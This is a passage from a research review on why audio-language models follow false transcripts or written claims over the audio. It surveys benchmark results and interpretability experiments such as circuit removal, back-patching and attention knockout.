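*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tests models on ALME, a benchmark of 57,602 recordings of spoken sentences in eight languages, each with a transcript in which one element is wrong. For example, the speaker says "his three daughters" and the transcript has "his two daughters". The model must choose between "three" and "two". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears. The text dominance ratio is the share of valid answers that match the transcript.

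This ratio can't be compared directly with the text influence rate, because it includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The accuracy without a transcript allows a rough conversion. Qwen2-Audio answered 77.9% correctly from the sound alone and 36.8% with the false transcript, so the transcript must have changed at least 53% of its right answers. The last column gives this minimum for each model.

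| Model | Right from sound alone | Followed the transcript | English | Chinese | Right answers overturned, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 17% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | 38% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 53% |

With clear instructions, text dominance is much weaker than the 98% in Wang and colleagues' test, though the task also changed from describing sounds to recognizing words. It persists even in Gemini, which recognizes the spoken sentences almost perfectly.

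Billa's main control replaces the recording with a Whisper transcript, so the model chooses between two written versions with the same reliability labels. Gemini then chose the false version 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. This comparison slightly favors the written condition because Billa left out the 6.7% of recordings in which Whisper got the key word wrong, but the rates would be only about 8% even if the models had followed the false text in all of those. The models can therefore follow an instruction to distrust a text, but they do so much less reliably when the trusted source is audio.

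Wording matters a great deal. Billa tried four prompts on Gemini with the English and Japanese recordings:

| Instruction about the transcript | Followed the transcript |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors, so answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| It is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors, so first transcribe what you hear | 33.0% |

The last result is surprising because transcribing the speech should draw the model's attention to it. Billa suggests that transcribing instead strengthens the model's reliance on text. Gemini may also have copied the false transcript rather than making its own. Reading its transcriptions could test this.

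The order of the inputs affects how often some models follow the text. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of ALME with synthetic speech in *Who Wins the Conflict?*. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 70–71% of cases when the text came after the audio, and in 47–50% when the audio came last. Ultravox followed it in 56–66% of cases in either order. Billa's prompts put the transcript after the recording, so his figure for Qwen2-Audio probably partly reflects a preference for whichever input comes last.

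### Tone, identity and newer models

A false claim about the speaker seems to override the sound even more often than a false word does. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues played acted speech to six open models along with a false statement such as "The speaker is an adult male". They asked each model to listen to the audio and warned that the description might not match it. The two "Sound alone" columns show accuracy without the statement.

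| Model | Emotion: sound alone | Emotion: followed the text | Speaker's gender: sound alone | Speaker's gender: followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audex | 60.9% | 98.7% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 50.4% | 68.8% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| SALMONN | 15.0% | 83.9% | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 13.5% | 93.1% | 51.3% | 96.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.9% | 78.3% | 56.1% | 89.1% |

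Guessing would score 12.5% on emotion and 50% on gender, so the last three models show little sign of recognizing either one. Because they have no better evidence than the text's statement, following it hardly counts as overriding the sound. The override is much clearer in DeSTA2.5, which identifies the speaker's gender from the sound almost without error but answers incorrectly 98.5% of the time when the text states the wrong gender.

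The models followed false statements about sarcasm less often, in 21–65% of cases. But they recognized sarcasm from the sound alone in only 14–21% of clips, so the lower rates don't show that they were using the audio.

Results for Qwen2-Audio allow a rough comparison of how often false text overrides spoken words and vocal traits. When Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt 300 of the English ALME items with synthetic speech, the model followed the false transcript in 79.3% of them, close to the 77.1% that Billa found with his own synthetic English speech. It followed false text about gender and emotion 94.9% and 98.7% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the form of the text, since "The speaker is an adult male" states the answer outright, while an altered transcript contains it as one word among many.

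The conflict can also lie within the recording, when someone's words suggest one thing and their delivery another. This tests the same preference for words, though the words are spoken rather than written. In *When Text Misleads*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 333 multiple-choice questions about dialogues in which the transcript suggests a plausible wrong answer. Eight audio models got 33.6–46.8% of them right and chose the misleading answer 29.7–39.9% of the time.

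Five text-only models that read the transcript chose the misleading answer 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the audio models. Hearing the dialogue therefore helped only a little, although the text-only group included strong commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7. Flawed questions may partly explain these results. The correct answers came from instructions telling the speakers how to behave, which they may not have followed clearly, and people checked only 350 of the full benchmark's 501 questions.

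There is little sign that newer open models resist text better. Audex, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2026, follows false claims about emotion exactly as often as Qwen2-Audio, from 2024. On the dialogues, Qwen3-Omni chose the misleading answer 34.2% of the time and its predecessor Qwen2.5-Omni 33.3%. On word conflicts, the commercial models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did far better than the two open ones, but both are old by now, so we can't tell from their scores whether the effect has shrunk in current commercial systems.

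### Questions that need no sound

A model can also answer from the text instead of the sound when the two don't conflict. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which anyone can answer without listening. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight audio models the questions from three benchmarks without any audio. They left the audio out rather than use silent clips because silence can itself affect the answers.

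| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

Foo and colleagues emphasize the fifth column, which shows that models keep 60–72% of their scores without hearing anything. That figure includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 50% with audio and 25% by guessing without it would still keep half of its score. The last column subtracts the guessing level from both scores, and the models then keep 29–45%, which is still a lot for tests of hearing.

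The audio models also did better without sound than the text models they were built from, which averaged 37.4% on MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% without sound, while its text model scored 45.5%. Foo and colleagues conclude that training on audio makes models better at answering from text. The training may teach a model which answers are typical for questions about sounds, or it may have included questions similar to those in MMAU.

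MMAU-Pro was meant to close this loophole. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) reports that text-only models score 16–30% on it, compared with the high 20s to low 40s on earlier benchmarks. In the newer tests, one text-only model scored 41.0% on its multiple-choice questions, and the audio models averaged 36.0% without sound. Hearing the clip added only 2.9 points on its questions about non-speech sounds. Audio helped much more on speech questions, adding about 25 to 28 points across the three benchmarks.

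Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question again with each piece. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, it got just 3.0–4.2% wrong on every piece. They infer that few questions require the whole clip. But a model that guesses independently on five pieces has a 76% chance of being right at least once, so the test would miss many questions that do require it. Average accuracy per piece avoids this problem. On sound and music questions, average accuracy with half of a clip was usually over 93% of accuracy with the whole clip. This is consistent with models still doing well on such questions after a large share of the audio tokens is removed.

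### Written labels in examples

Prompts can include worked examples, each with a recording and the right answer. Learning from these examples, called in-context learning, works only if the model connects the answers with the sounds. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in six audio models on transcription, recognizing emotion and the speaker's gender, and MMAU questions. The examples taught the models the answer format but didn't make their answers more accurate. With one example, Phi-4-multimodal followed the requested format 98.6% of the time, up from 60.1%.

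One experiment tested what the models took from the examples by removing the task description, leaving only recordings and labels, and shuffling the labels so that each recording had another one's answer. Emotion accuracy hardly changed in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal. Gender accuracy fell only in Qwen2.5-Omni, when there were many examples. Transcription became clearly worse in both models, because a wrong transcript doesn't show what the task is.

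They then used attention knockout, blocking every position at every layer from attending to either the labels or the recordings in the examples. With the labels blocked, accuracy on emotion and gender fell to almost zero in both models. With the recordings blocked, it stayed well above zero, except on gender in Qwen2.5-Omni, where it also collapsed. Transcription got much worse in both cases.

The written labels were the only part of the prompt that defined the task, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving valid answers, as it did when Billa erased the text from Ultravox's hidden states. The knockout therefore shows that labels tell a model what kind of answer to give, but not that they override the sound of the clip. Piao and colleagues deliberately left out text-only models, so their results also can't show whether this reliance on labels is specific to audio.

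### The same conflict with pictures

The closest visual counterpart to the test by Wang and colleagues is *Words or Vision* (2025), which also pairs each question with an accurate and a false description, but of a picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that models in that study sometimes followed the false description, and that how often they did so depended on the relevance of the text, the order of the tokens and the size of the model. For sound, order matters in Qwen2-Audio, and size makes a modest difference. Audio Flamingo 2's text influence rate fell from 66.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 58.7% at 3 billion. Relevance made no clear difference when Wang and colleagues sorted their contradicting descriptions by similarity to the audio.

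Vision-language models don't always favor text. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour and Aminnaseri (2025) built five sets of mismatched pictures and texts on mathematics, science and visual descriptions. They subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the picture. The result ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 depending on the task and model. Models followed the text more often on simple questions and shifted toward the picture on complex ones. In the tests on sound, when the prompt left the choice open, no model leaned as far toward the audio as the +56.8 result leans toward the picture.

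A model may follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text is clearer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two with a mathematical model that combines the strength of each source's evidence with a bias toward one source. It predicts which source vision-language models will follow when the picture or text is degraded in new ways. Suppose a blurry picture favors "red" by 3 to 1 and a caption favors "blue" by 20 to 1. In natural logarithms, the evidence is 1.1 for red and 3.0 for blue. Even if the vision-language model gives the picture one and a half times the weight of the caption, the evidence for red rises only to 1.65, and the answer is "blue". Barua and colleagues find that models can follow text while weighting visual evidence more heavily.

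The same reasoning applies to the results on voices. Phi-4-multimodal can barely recognize emotion, so weak acoustic evidence may be enough to explain why it follows the text. DeSTA2.5 recognizes a speaker's gender 99.3% of the time, so weak evidence is unlikely to explain its results, and a bias toward text is more plausible.

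## Where in the network does the audio evidence lose to text?

When a model follows false text about a recording, the sound could lose its influence at three points. In *poor encoding*, the states that enter the language model contain too little information about the relevant sound. In *failed transfer*, the audio positions hold the information, but it doesn't reach the question and answer positions. In *outvoting*, the information reaches the answer position but has less effect there than the text. Peng and Nuchged divide errors about tone of voice in much the same way, but add a category for models that represent the wrong tone.

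The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Probes | Activation patching | Blocking the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor encoding | Fail at the language model's input | Copying audio states doesn't help | The model guesses |
| Failed transfer | Succeed at the audio positions, fail at the answer position | Copying in question states that have absorbed the sound restores the right answer | The answer follows the sound if the text was preventing the transfer |
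| Outvoting | Succeed at the answer position, even when the answer follows the text | Strengthening the audio states shifts the answer | The answer follows the sound |

A model that answers well from sound alone can encode the sound and transfer it when no false text is present. If transfer fails in such a model, the text must be interfering with it. Removing the text should therefore help whether the cause is failed transfer or outvoting. The clearest way to tell the two apart is to probe the answer position while the false text is in the prompt. Cho and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues each trace such conflicts inside audio models, but neither study reports this test. Their evidence is much stronger against poor encoding than for failed transfer or outvoting.

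### Does the sound reach the language model?

Banerjee and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2-Audio to identify the speaker's gender. The probes were 100% accurate from layer 13 of the audio encoder onward, and the information was still present after the projector. Gender is easy to hear, though, so this result may not extend to emotion, which the model names correctly in only 54.1% of clips without text.

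Peng and Nuchged probed emotion and intonation at the same point in four models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5, probes on the projector's output identified emotion with 69–92% accuracy, depending on the collection of recordings. That was 28 to 35 points higher than probes on an untrained copy of the encoder. In Phi-4-multimodal, by contrast, probes on the encoder never exceeded 52% accuracy on one collection in which actors spoke matched sentences, which was below the untrained baseline. Poor encoding therefore probably explains part of why Phi-4 follows false text about emotion.

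Billa gives two further reasons to look beyond the encoder. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered more questions correctly from the recordings than from Whisper's transcripts of them (97.2% against 93.9%), yet false text overrode the recordings far more often than it overrode the transcripts. Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on conflicts about numbers and adjectives and tested it on other kinds of conflict. Training only the projector made the model follow the text more often, while training the language model's attention made it do so less often. If a weak audio signal were the main problem, training the projector should have helped.

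Information can also be present in a form that later layers don't use, like the pitch value in the toy hidden state. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes something similar in real models. A decoder could read emotion from directions in the hidden state other than those that separate the answer options, even for speakers it hadn't trained on. Replacing these other directions changed the answers very little (the largest effect was 0.02), while replacing the directions that line up with the options, or the whole state, had a strong effect. The later layers can therefore respond to a change at that depth, but they make little use of the directions where much of the emotion information lies. The experiment replaced only four directions at a time, so it could have missed information that is spread more widely.

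### Removing the text circuit

Cho and colleagues studied how Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox handle conflicts between spoken and written words. They took sentences from ALME and synthesized speech for the original and altered versions of each, so that either could be spoken or written. For example, the recording says that closed stations appear in normal font, the transcript says open stations do, and the model chooses between "open" and "closed".

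Their prompt asks for an answer based on "the provided inputs" and doesn't say which input to trust, so neither answer is wrong. They use "audio accuracy" to mean the share of answers that match the recording, and they treat 50% as an even balance between audio and text.

They first looked for the attention heads and neurons that matter when a model works from the text alone, and then from the audio alone. Testing every component by patching would take too long, so they estimated each component's effect:

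$$S(v) = \big(a_v^{\text{orig}} - a_v^{\text{alt}}\big)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(\tilde e_k)$$

$a_v$ is the activation of component $v$ for the original or the altered sentence. $F$ is the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one, and the $\tilde e_k$ are five inputs on a straight line between the two sentences. If a component's activation differs by 2 between the sentences, and each unit of activation raises $F$ by 0.3 on average, its estimated effect is 0.6. The highest-ranked 20% of components in Qwen2-Audio, and 10% in Ultravox, were enough to reproduce over 80% of each model's behavior.

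Tests on audio like those Nikankin and colleagues ran on images gave a similar result. The components a model uses to process a recording can't be swapped with those it uses to process the transcript, but the components it uses at the question and answer positions can be.

In the example Cho and colleagues show, components at the transcript's positions matter more than those at the audio positions, and matter into deeper layers. They don't identify a layer at which the text's answer overtakes the sound's, and leave the exact place where the two combine to future work. Their main causal evidence comes from replacing the text circuit's activations at the transcript's positions with average activations, then doing the same for the audio circuit at the audio positions. The table gives the share of answers that match the recording, averaged over the four kinds of altered word in English.

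| Model | Nothing removed | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 39% | 78% | 22% | 49% |
| Ultravox | 28% | 90% | 3% | 40% |

When the text circuit is removed, both models usually answer from the recording. The audio information was therefore already available to them, so poor encoding can't explain why they follow the text in these conflicts.

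The table doesn't establish Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio. Removing the text circuit at the transcript's positions leaves the model with little to read there, so it has to rely on the recording. The same rise would occur if the model added up evidence from both sources and the text supplied more of it.

A rough calculation can compare the two accounts. If the evidence simply adds up, the log-odds of following the recording should satisfy

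$$\ell_{\text{both}} = \ell_{\text{text removed}} + \ell_{\text{audio removed}} - \ell_{\text{both removed}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For Ultravox this gives 2.23 − 3.57 + 0.43 = −0.91, which predicts that 29% of answers follow the recording. The actual figure is 28%, so addition alone can explain it. For Qwen2-Audio, addition predicts 51% but the actual figure is 39%, so there may also be some suppression. The calculation treats average shares as probabilities for a single question, so it can only suggest that the two models differ.

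### Back-patching on images

Cho and colleagues then tried to strengthen the audio evidence instead of deleting the text. They used back-patching, a method Nikankin and colleagues had adapted from work on text-only models to help vision-language models.

In their models, image states came to resemble text states only after the question tokens had read them. Nikankin and colleagues reasoned that the model would answer better if the late, more text-like states were available sooner. The procedure has four steps:

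1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and save the hidden states at all image positions after a late layer (the source).
2. Start a second run on the same prompt.
3. When the second run reaches an earlier layer (the destination), overwrite the states at the image positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the run continue, so that the following layers process the saved states again and the question tokens can attend to them.

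The copy can cover one, three or five neighboring layers. For counting objects, the best setting for Qwen2-VL replaced the states from layers 14 to 16 with those from layers 19 to 21.

Across five tasks and three models, back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with the text versions of the tasks. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for Qwen2-VL recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark, and the largest was 17.8 points, for Pixtral judging the mood of a scene. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points. These figures use the best pair of layers for each case, which favors the method somewhat.

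Running layers twice gives a model extra computation, which might help on its own. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions of the tasks. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, so extra computation probably isn't the main reason images improved. Repeating the patch several times usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because the states became too different from those in training.

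These tasks show that an image can be more useful when its late-layer states are available at earlier layers, but none of them includes a caption that contradicts the image.

### Back-patching on speech

Cho and colleagues applied the same four steps to the audio positions. They used 50 examples to choose the layers for each language and type of conflict, then measured the effect on 100 others. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers matching the recording rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox.

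The rise from 30% to 46% could mean that the patch only made the model guess, since random guessing between two options would also bring the share matching the recording close to 50%. Two results make this unlikely. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at 92% when the transcript matched the recording. In Qwen3-Omni, tested only in English, the patch raised the share matching the recording from 48% to 64%, more than guessing would produce.

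The gains are uneven, however:

- In English, Qwen2-Audio gained 10 points and Ultravox only 3, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.
- With natural recordings instead of synthetic speech, the average gain fell to 13 points in Qwen2-Audio and 2 points in Ultravox.
- With one fixed pair of layers for every setting (31 to 3), Qwen2-Audio gained 6 points on average. In English it lost 4.

The 92% result is also limited evidence that back-patching does no harm. A matching transcript contains the answer, so a model that had stopped using the recording could still score that high. Testing the patched model on recordings without a transcript would be a better check, and would also show whether back-patching helps a model understand speech as it does images.

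Back-patching also increased the norm of the audio states, by about 46% in Qwen2-Audio and 24% in Ultravox, and attention from the answer position to the audio rose on average. In 23 of the 32 combinations of language and conflict type, the best source layer for Qwen2-Audio was its last, and the destination was usually one of the first four layers. Cho and colleagues interpret the larger norm as amplification that helps the audio compete with the text. If so, back-patching may work in audio models by strengthening the audio states, not only by making them available in earlier layers.

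### A replication that found no gain

Banerjee and colleagues tested back-patching in Qwen2-Audio on their conflicts about the speaker's voice. To measure the conflict, they calculated the decision margin:

$$\text{margin} = \ln P(\text{label the sound supports}) - \ln P(\text{label the text claims})$$

For emotion, the margin started at about −7.4, so the model gave the claimed emotion roughly 1,600 times the probability of the real one. The best patch raised the margin by 0.87, which still left the claimed emotion about 700 times as probable. Multiplying the audio states by up to five didn't reduce text dominance, and at a factor of five, accuracy on prompts whose claim was true fell from 100% to 10%.

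To check whether their version of back-patching worked, Banerjee and colleagues then repeated Cho and colleagues' test on English word conflicts. They synthesized new speech for 300 ALME items and used the published layers for each type of conflict. The share of answers matching the recording rose from 20.7% to 21.3%, as the patch corrected 14 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong.

The published gain of 16 points used for comparison is Qwen2-Audio's average over eight languages. For English, Cho and colleagues report 10 points. The replication's 95% interval reaches only 4 points, so it still excludes a 10-point gain. Different synthetic voices may explain some of the discrepancy, and Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity to the exact setup. The small and sometimes negative English gains in the original study are consistent with that explanation.

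Back-patching failed on words too, so its failure on tone is no evidence about whether the two kinds of conflict have the same cause, as Banerjee and colleagues themselves conclude.

### A false claim spreads through the prompt

They also aimed to weaken the text's influence. Their attribution scores gave the text about 18 times as much influence on the answer as the audio, so they used attention knockout to stop later positions from attending to the false claim.

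In a multiple-choice prompt, the first intervention blocked only the answer position from attending to the claim, at all 32 layers. This had almost no effect. The share of answers matching the sound stayed at 0% for emotion and rose from 6.7% to 8.3% for gender.

The block fails because other tokens have already copied the claim. Suppose the prompt states that the speaker is an adult male, asks for the speaker's gender, and lists "male" and "female" as options. In the early layers, the word "gender" and the options attend to the claim and store its content in their hidden states. The answer position then reads the claim from those tokens. Much of the information from sounds and images also reaches the answer through the question and options. Chen and colleagues found that option words take in information about the recording, so the same few tokens may hold information from both sound and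 text.

The next block stopped every position after the claim from attending to it:

| Positions that can't read the claim | Emotion: matches the sound | Emotion: accuracy with a true claim | Gender: matches the sound | Gender: accuracy with a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Answer position | 0% | 100% | 8.3% | 100% |
| All positions after the claim | 53.3% | 36.7% | 71.7% | 80.0% |

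For emotion, 53.3% is almost exactly what Qwen2-Audio scores from sound alone, so the block seems to have removed the claim's influence entirely. This is expected, since no later token could read the claim. The drop with true claims is also partly expected, because the model had been getting 100% by copying the correct answer from the prompt. For gender, though, the model scores 98.7% from sound alone, so the fall to 71.7–80.0% suggests that the block also impaired the model.

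A narrower block worked when the model described the voice in its own words. Banerjee and colleagues stopped the generated words from attending to the claim only in layers 10 to 21. The share of descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 37.5% for emotion and from 100% to 43.3% for gender. Blocking this attention only in late layers didn't change either share.

The researchers reapply this block at every step of the description because each generated word adds a new position that can attend to the claim, or to earlier generated words that have already picked it up. A multiple-choice answer, by contrast, comes from a single position. If the block covered only the first word of a description, the second position could still attend to "adult male" in the prompt and pass that information on to the third.

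Banerjee and colleagues write that the effect appears only in free-form generation, but in their multiple-choice results, blocking all positions at all layers also works, though with greater drawbacks. The narrower block seems to be enough only in free-form generation. They suggest that the model can store the claim in more places when the prompt is multiple-choice, because the options also contain it.

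One control removed the recording, leaving the written claim as the only evidence, and blocked the generated words from attending to the claim at every layer. The model still named the claimed gender 90% of the time, so the generated words must have obtained the claim from somewhere else, most likely from the question tokens that had copied it. This remaining influence was enough to determine the answer without a recording, but when a recording contradicted the claim, the description named the right gender 70% of the time. That looks more like the model weighing two sources than like one source blocking the other.

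### Comparing the repairs

The table compares the repairs on a common scale where possible. "Follows the sound" is the share of answers that match the recording when the text contradicts it. The last column gives accuracy when the text and the recording agree, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| Repair | Model and type of conflict | Follows the sound | Accuracy when text and sound agree |
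|---|---|---|---|
| Back-patching, layers chosen per setting (Cho and colleagues) | Qwen2-Audio, words, eight languages | 30% → 46% | 92% → 92% |
| Back-patching, layers chosen per setting (Cho and colleagues) | Ultravox, words, eight languages | 41% → 48% | – |
| Back-patching, repeated test (Banerjee and colleagues) | Qwen2-Audio, words, English | 21% → 21% | – |
| Blocking the claim at all later positions | Qwen2-Audio, emotion, multiple choice | 0% → 53% | 100% → 37% |
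| Blocking the claim at all later positions | Qwen2-Audio, gender, multiple choice | 7% → 72% | 100% → 80% |
| Blocking the claim for generated words, layers 10–21 | Qwen2-Audio, emotion, free-form | 0% → 50% | 77% → 90% |
| Blocking the claim for generated words, layers 10–21 | Qwen2-Audio, gender, free-form | 0% → 57% | 93% → 100% |
| Warning that the transcript is corrupted (Billa) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, words, English and Japanese | 81% → 96% | – |

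Weakening the text changed the answers more than strengthening the sound did. This comparison is loose because the blocks were tested on claims about voices, while back-patching was tested mainly on words. The free-form tests also used few items, and the 95% interval for how often the model named the false emotion after the block runs from 21% to 57%. The rise in accuracy with true claims, from 77% to 90%, may be chance.

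Blocking the claim requires knowing in advance which sentence to distrust, and it weakens a correct claim just as much as a false one. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test cases where the sound is ambiguous and the text is right. Back-patching doesn't require choosing a sentence, but its layers have to be tuned. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* also avoids choosing a sentence. It selects the attention heads whose attention to the audio best predicts a correct answer, and steers the model through those. The simplest repair in the table is a warning in the prompt, which worked well on a strong commercial model. A similar warning helped Qwen2-Audio much less in Wang and colleagues' test on everyday sounds.

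### Do sound and images lose for the same reason?

Cho and colleagues justify back-patching for sound with the argument Nikankin and colleagues made for images, that the input takes on a text-like form too late. In both cases, similarity to text states rises with depth, and back-patching can help. But the two studies tested different effects, and neither result implies the other. In the image study, back-patching improved accuracy on pictures with no competing text. In the audio study, it shifted models toward the recording when a transcript contradicted it.

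In both cases, the evidence that states resemble text only in late layers comes from comparing states only within the same layer. Such comparisons could miss early states that resemble text from deeper layers, a pattern Krojer and colleagues found for images.

Text positions in Qwen2-Audio take in the recording late, from around layer 18 in the patching test by Chen and colleagues, but they copy a written claim in the early layers, according to Banerjee and colleagues. The claim would then reach those positions before the sound, so supplying the sound in earlier layers should help. If this timing is the main reason audio loses to text, Voxtral, whose text positions take in the sound earliest, should resist false text better than Qwen2-Audio. Testing Voxtral on the same conflicts would be informative, as would back-patching on pictures with false captions.

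Studies of vision-language models suggest that the outcome of a conflict between image and text also depends on particular attention heads. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) showed models pictures with mismatched captions, such as a dog labeled as a cat, and asked what one of the two sources contained. Some models tended to report the picture regardless of the question, while others tended to report the caption. They also found "router heads" that promote the answer from whichever source the question asks about, and adjusting these heads improved performance.

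*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines a different conflict, between what a picture shows and what the model knows about an object's usual color. Removing a small set of attention heads changed 68–96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, while answers based on the picture mostly stayed the same. In those models, the picture determines the answer by default, and these heads let prior knowledge override it. Similarly, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox mostly answer from the recording once the text circuit is removed. But prior knowledge is stored in the model's weights and a false transcript is in the prompt, so the heads involved could be quite different.

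Back-patching has therefore helped with both sound and images, but this doesn't show that models fail on both for the same reason. It makes the states stronger, more processed and available earlier all at once, and a model could benefit from any of these changes. There is better evidence for a shared route, since written claims, sounds and pictures all affect a multiple-choice answer largely through the question and option tokens. For sound, most of the remaining evidence suggests that text usually outweighs audio when the model forms its answer, although Phi-4's weak encoding of emotion is an exception.
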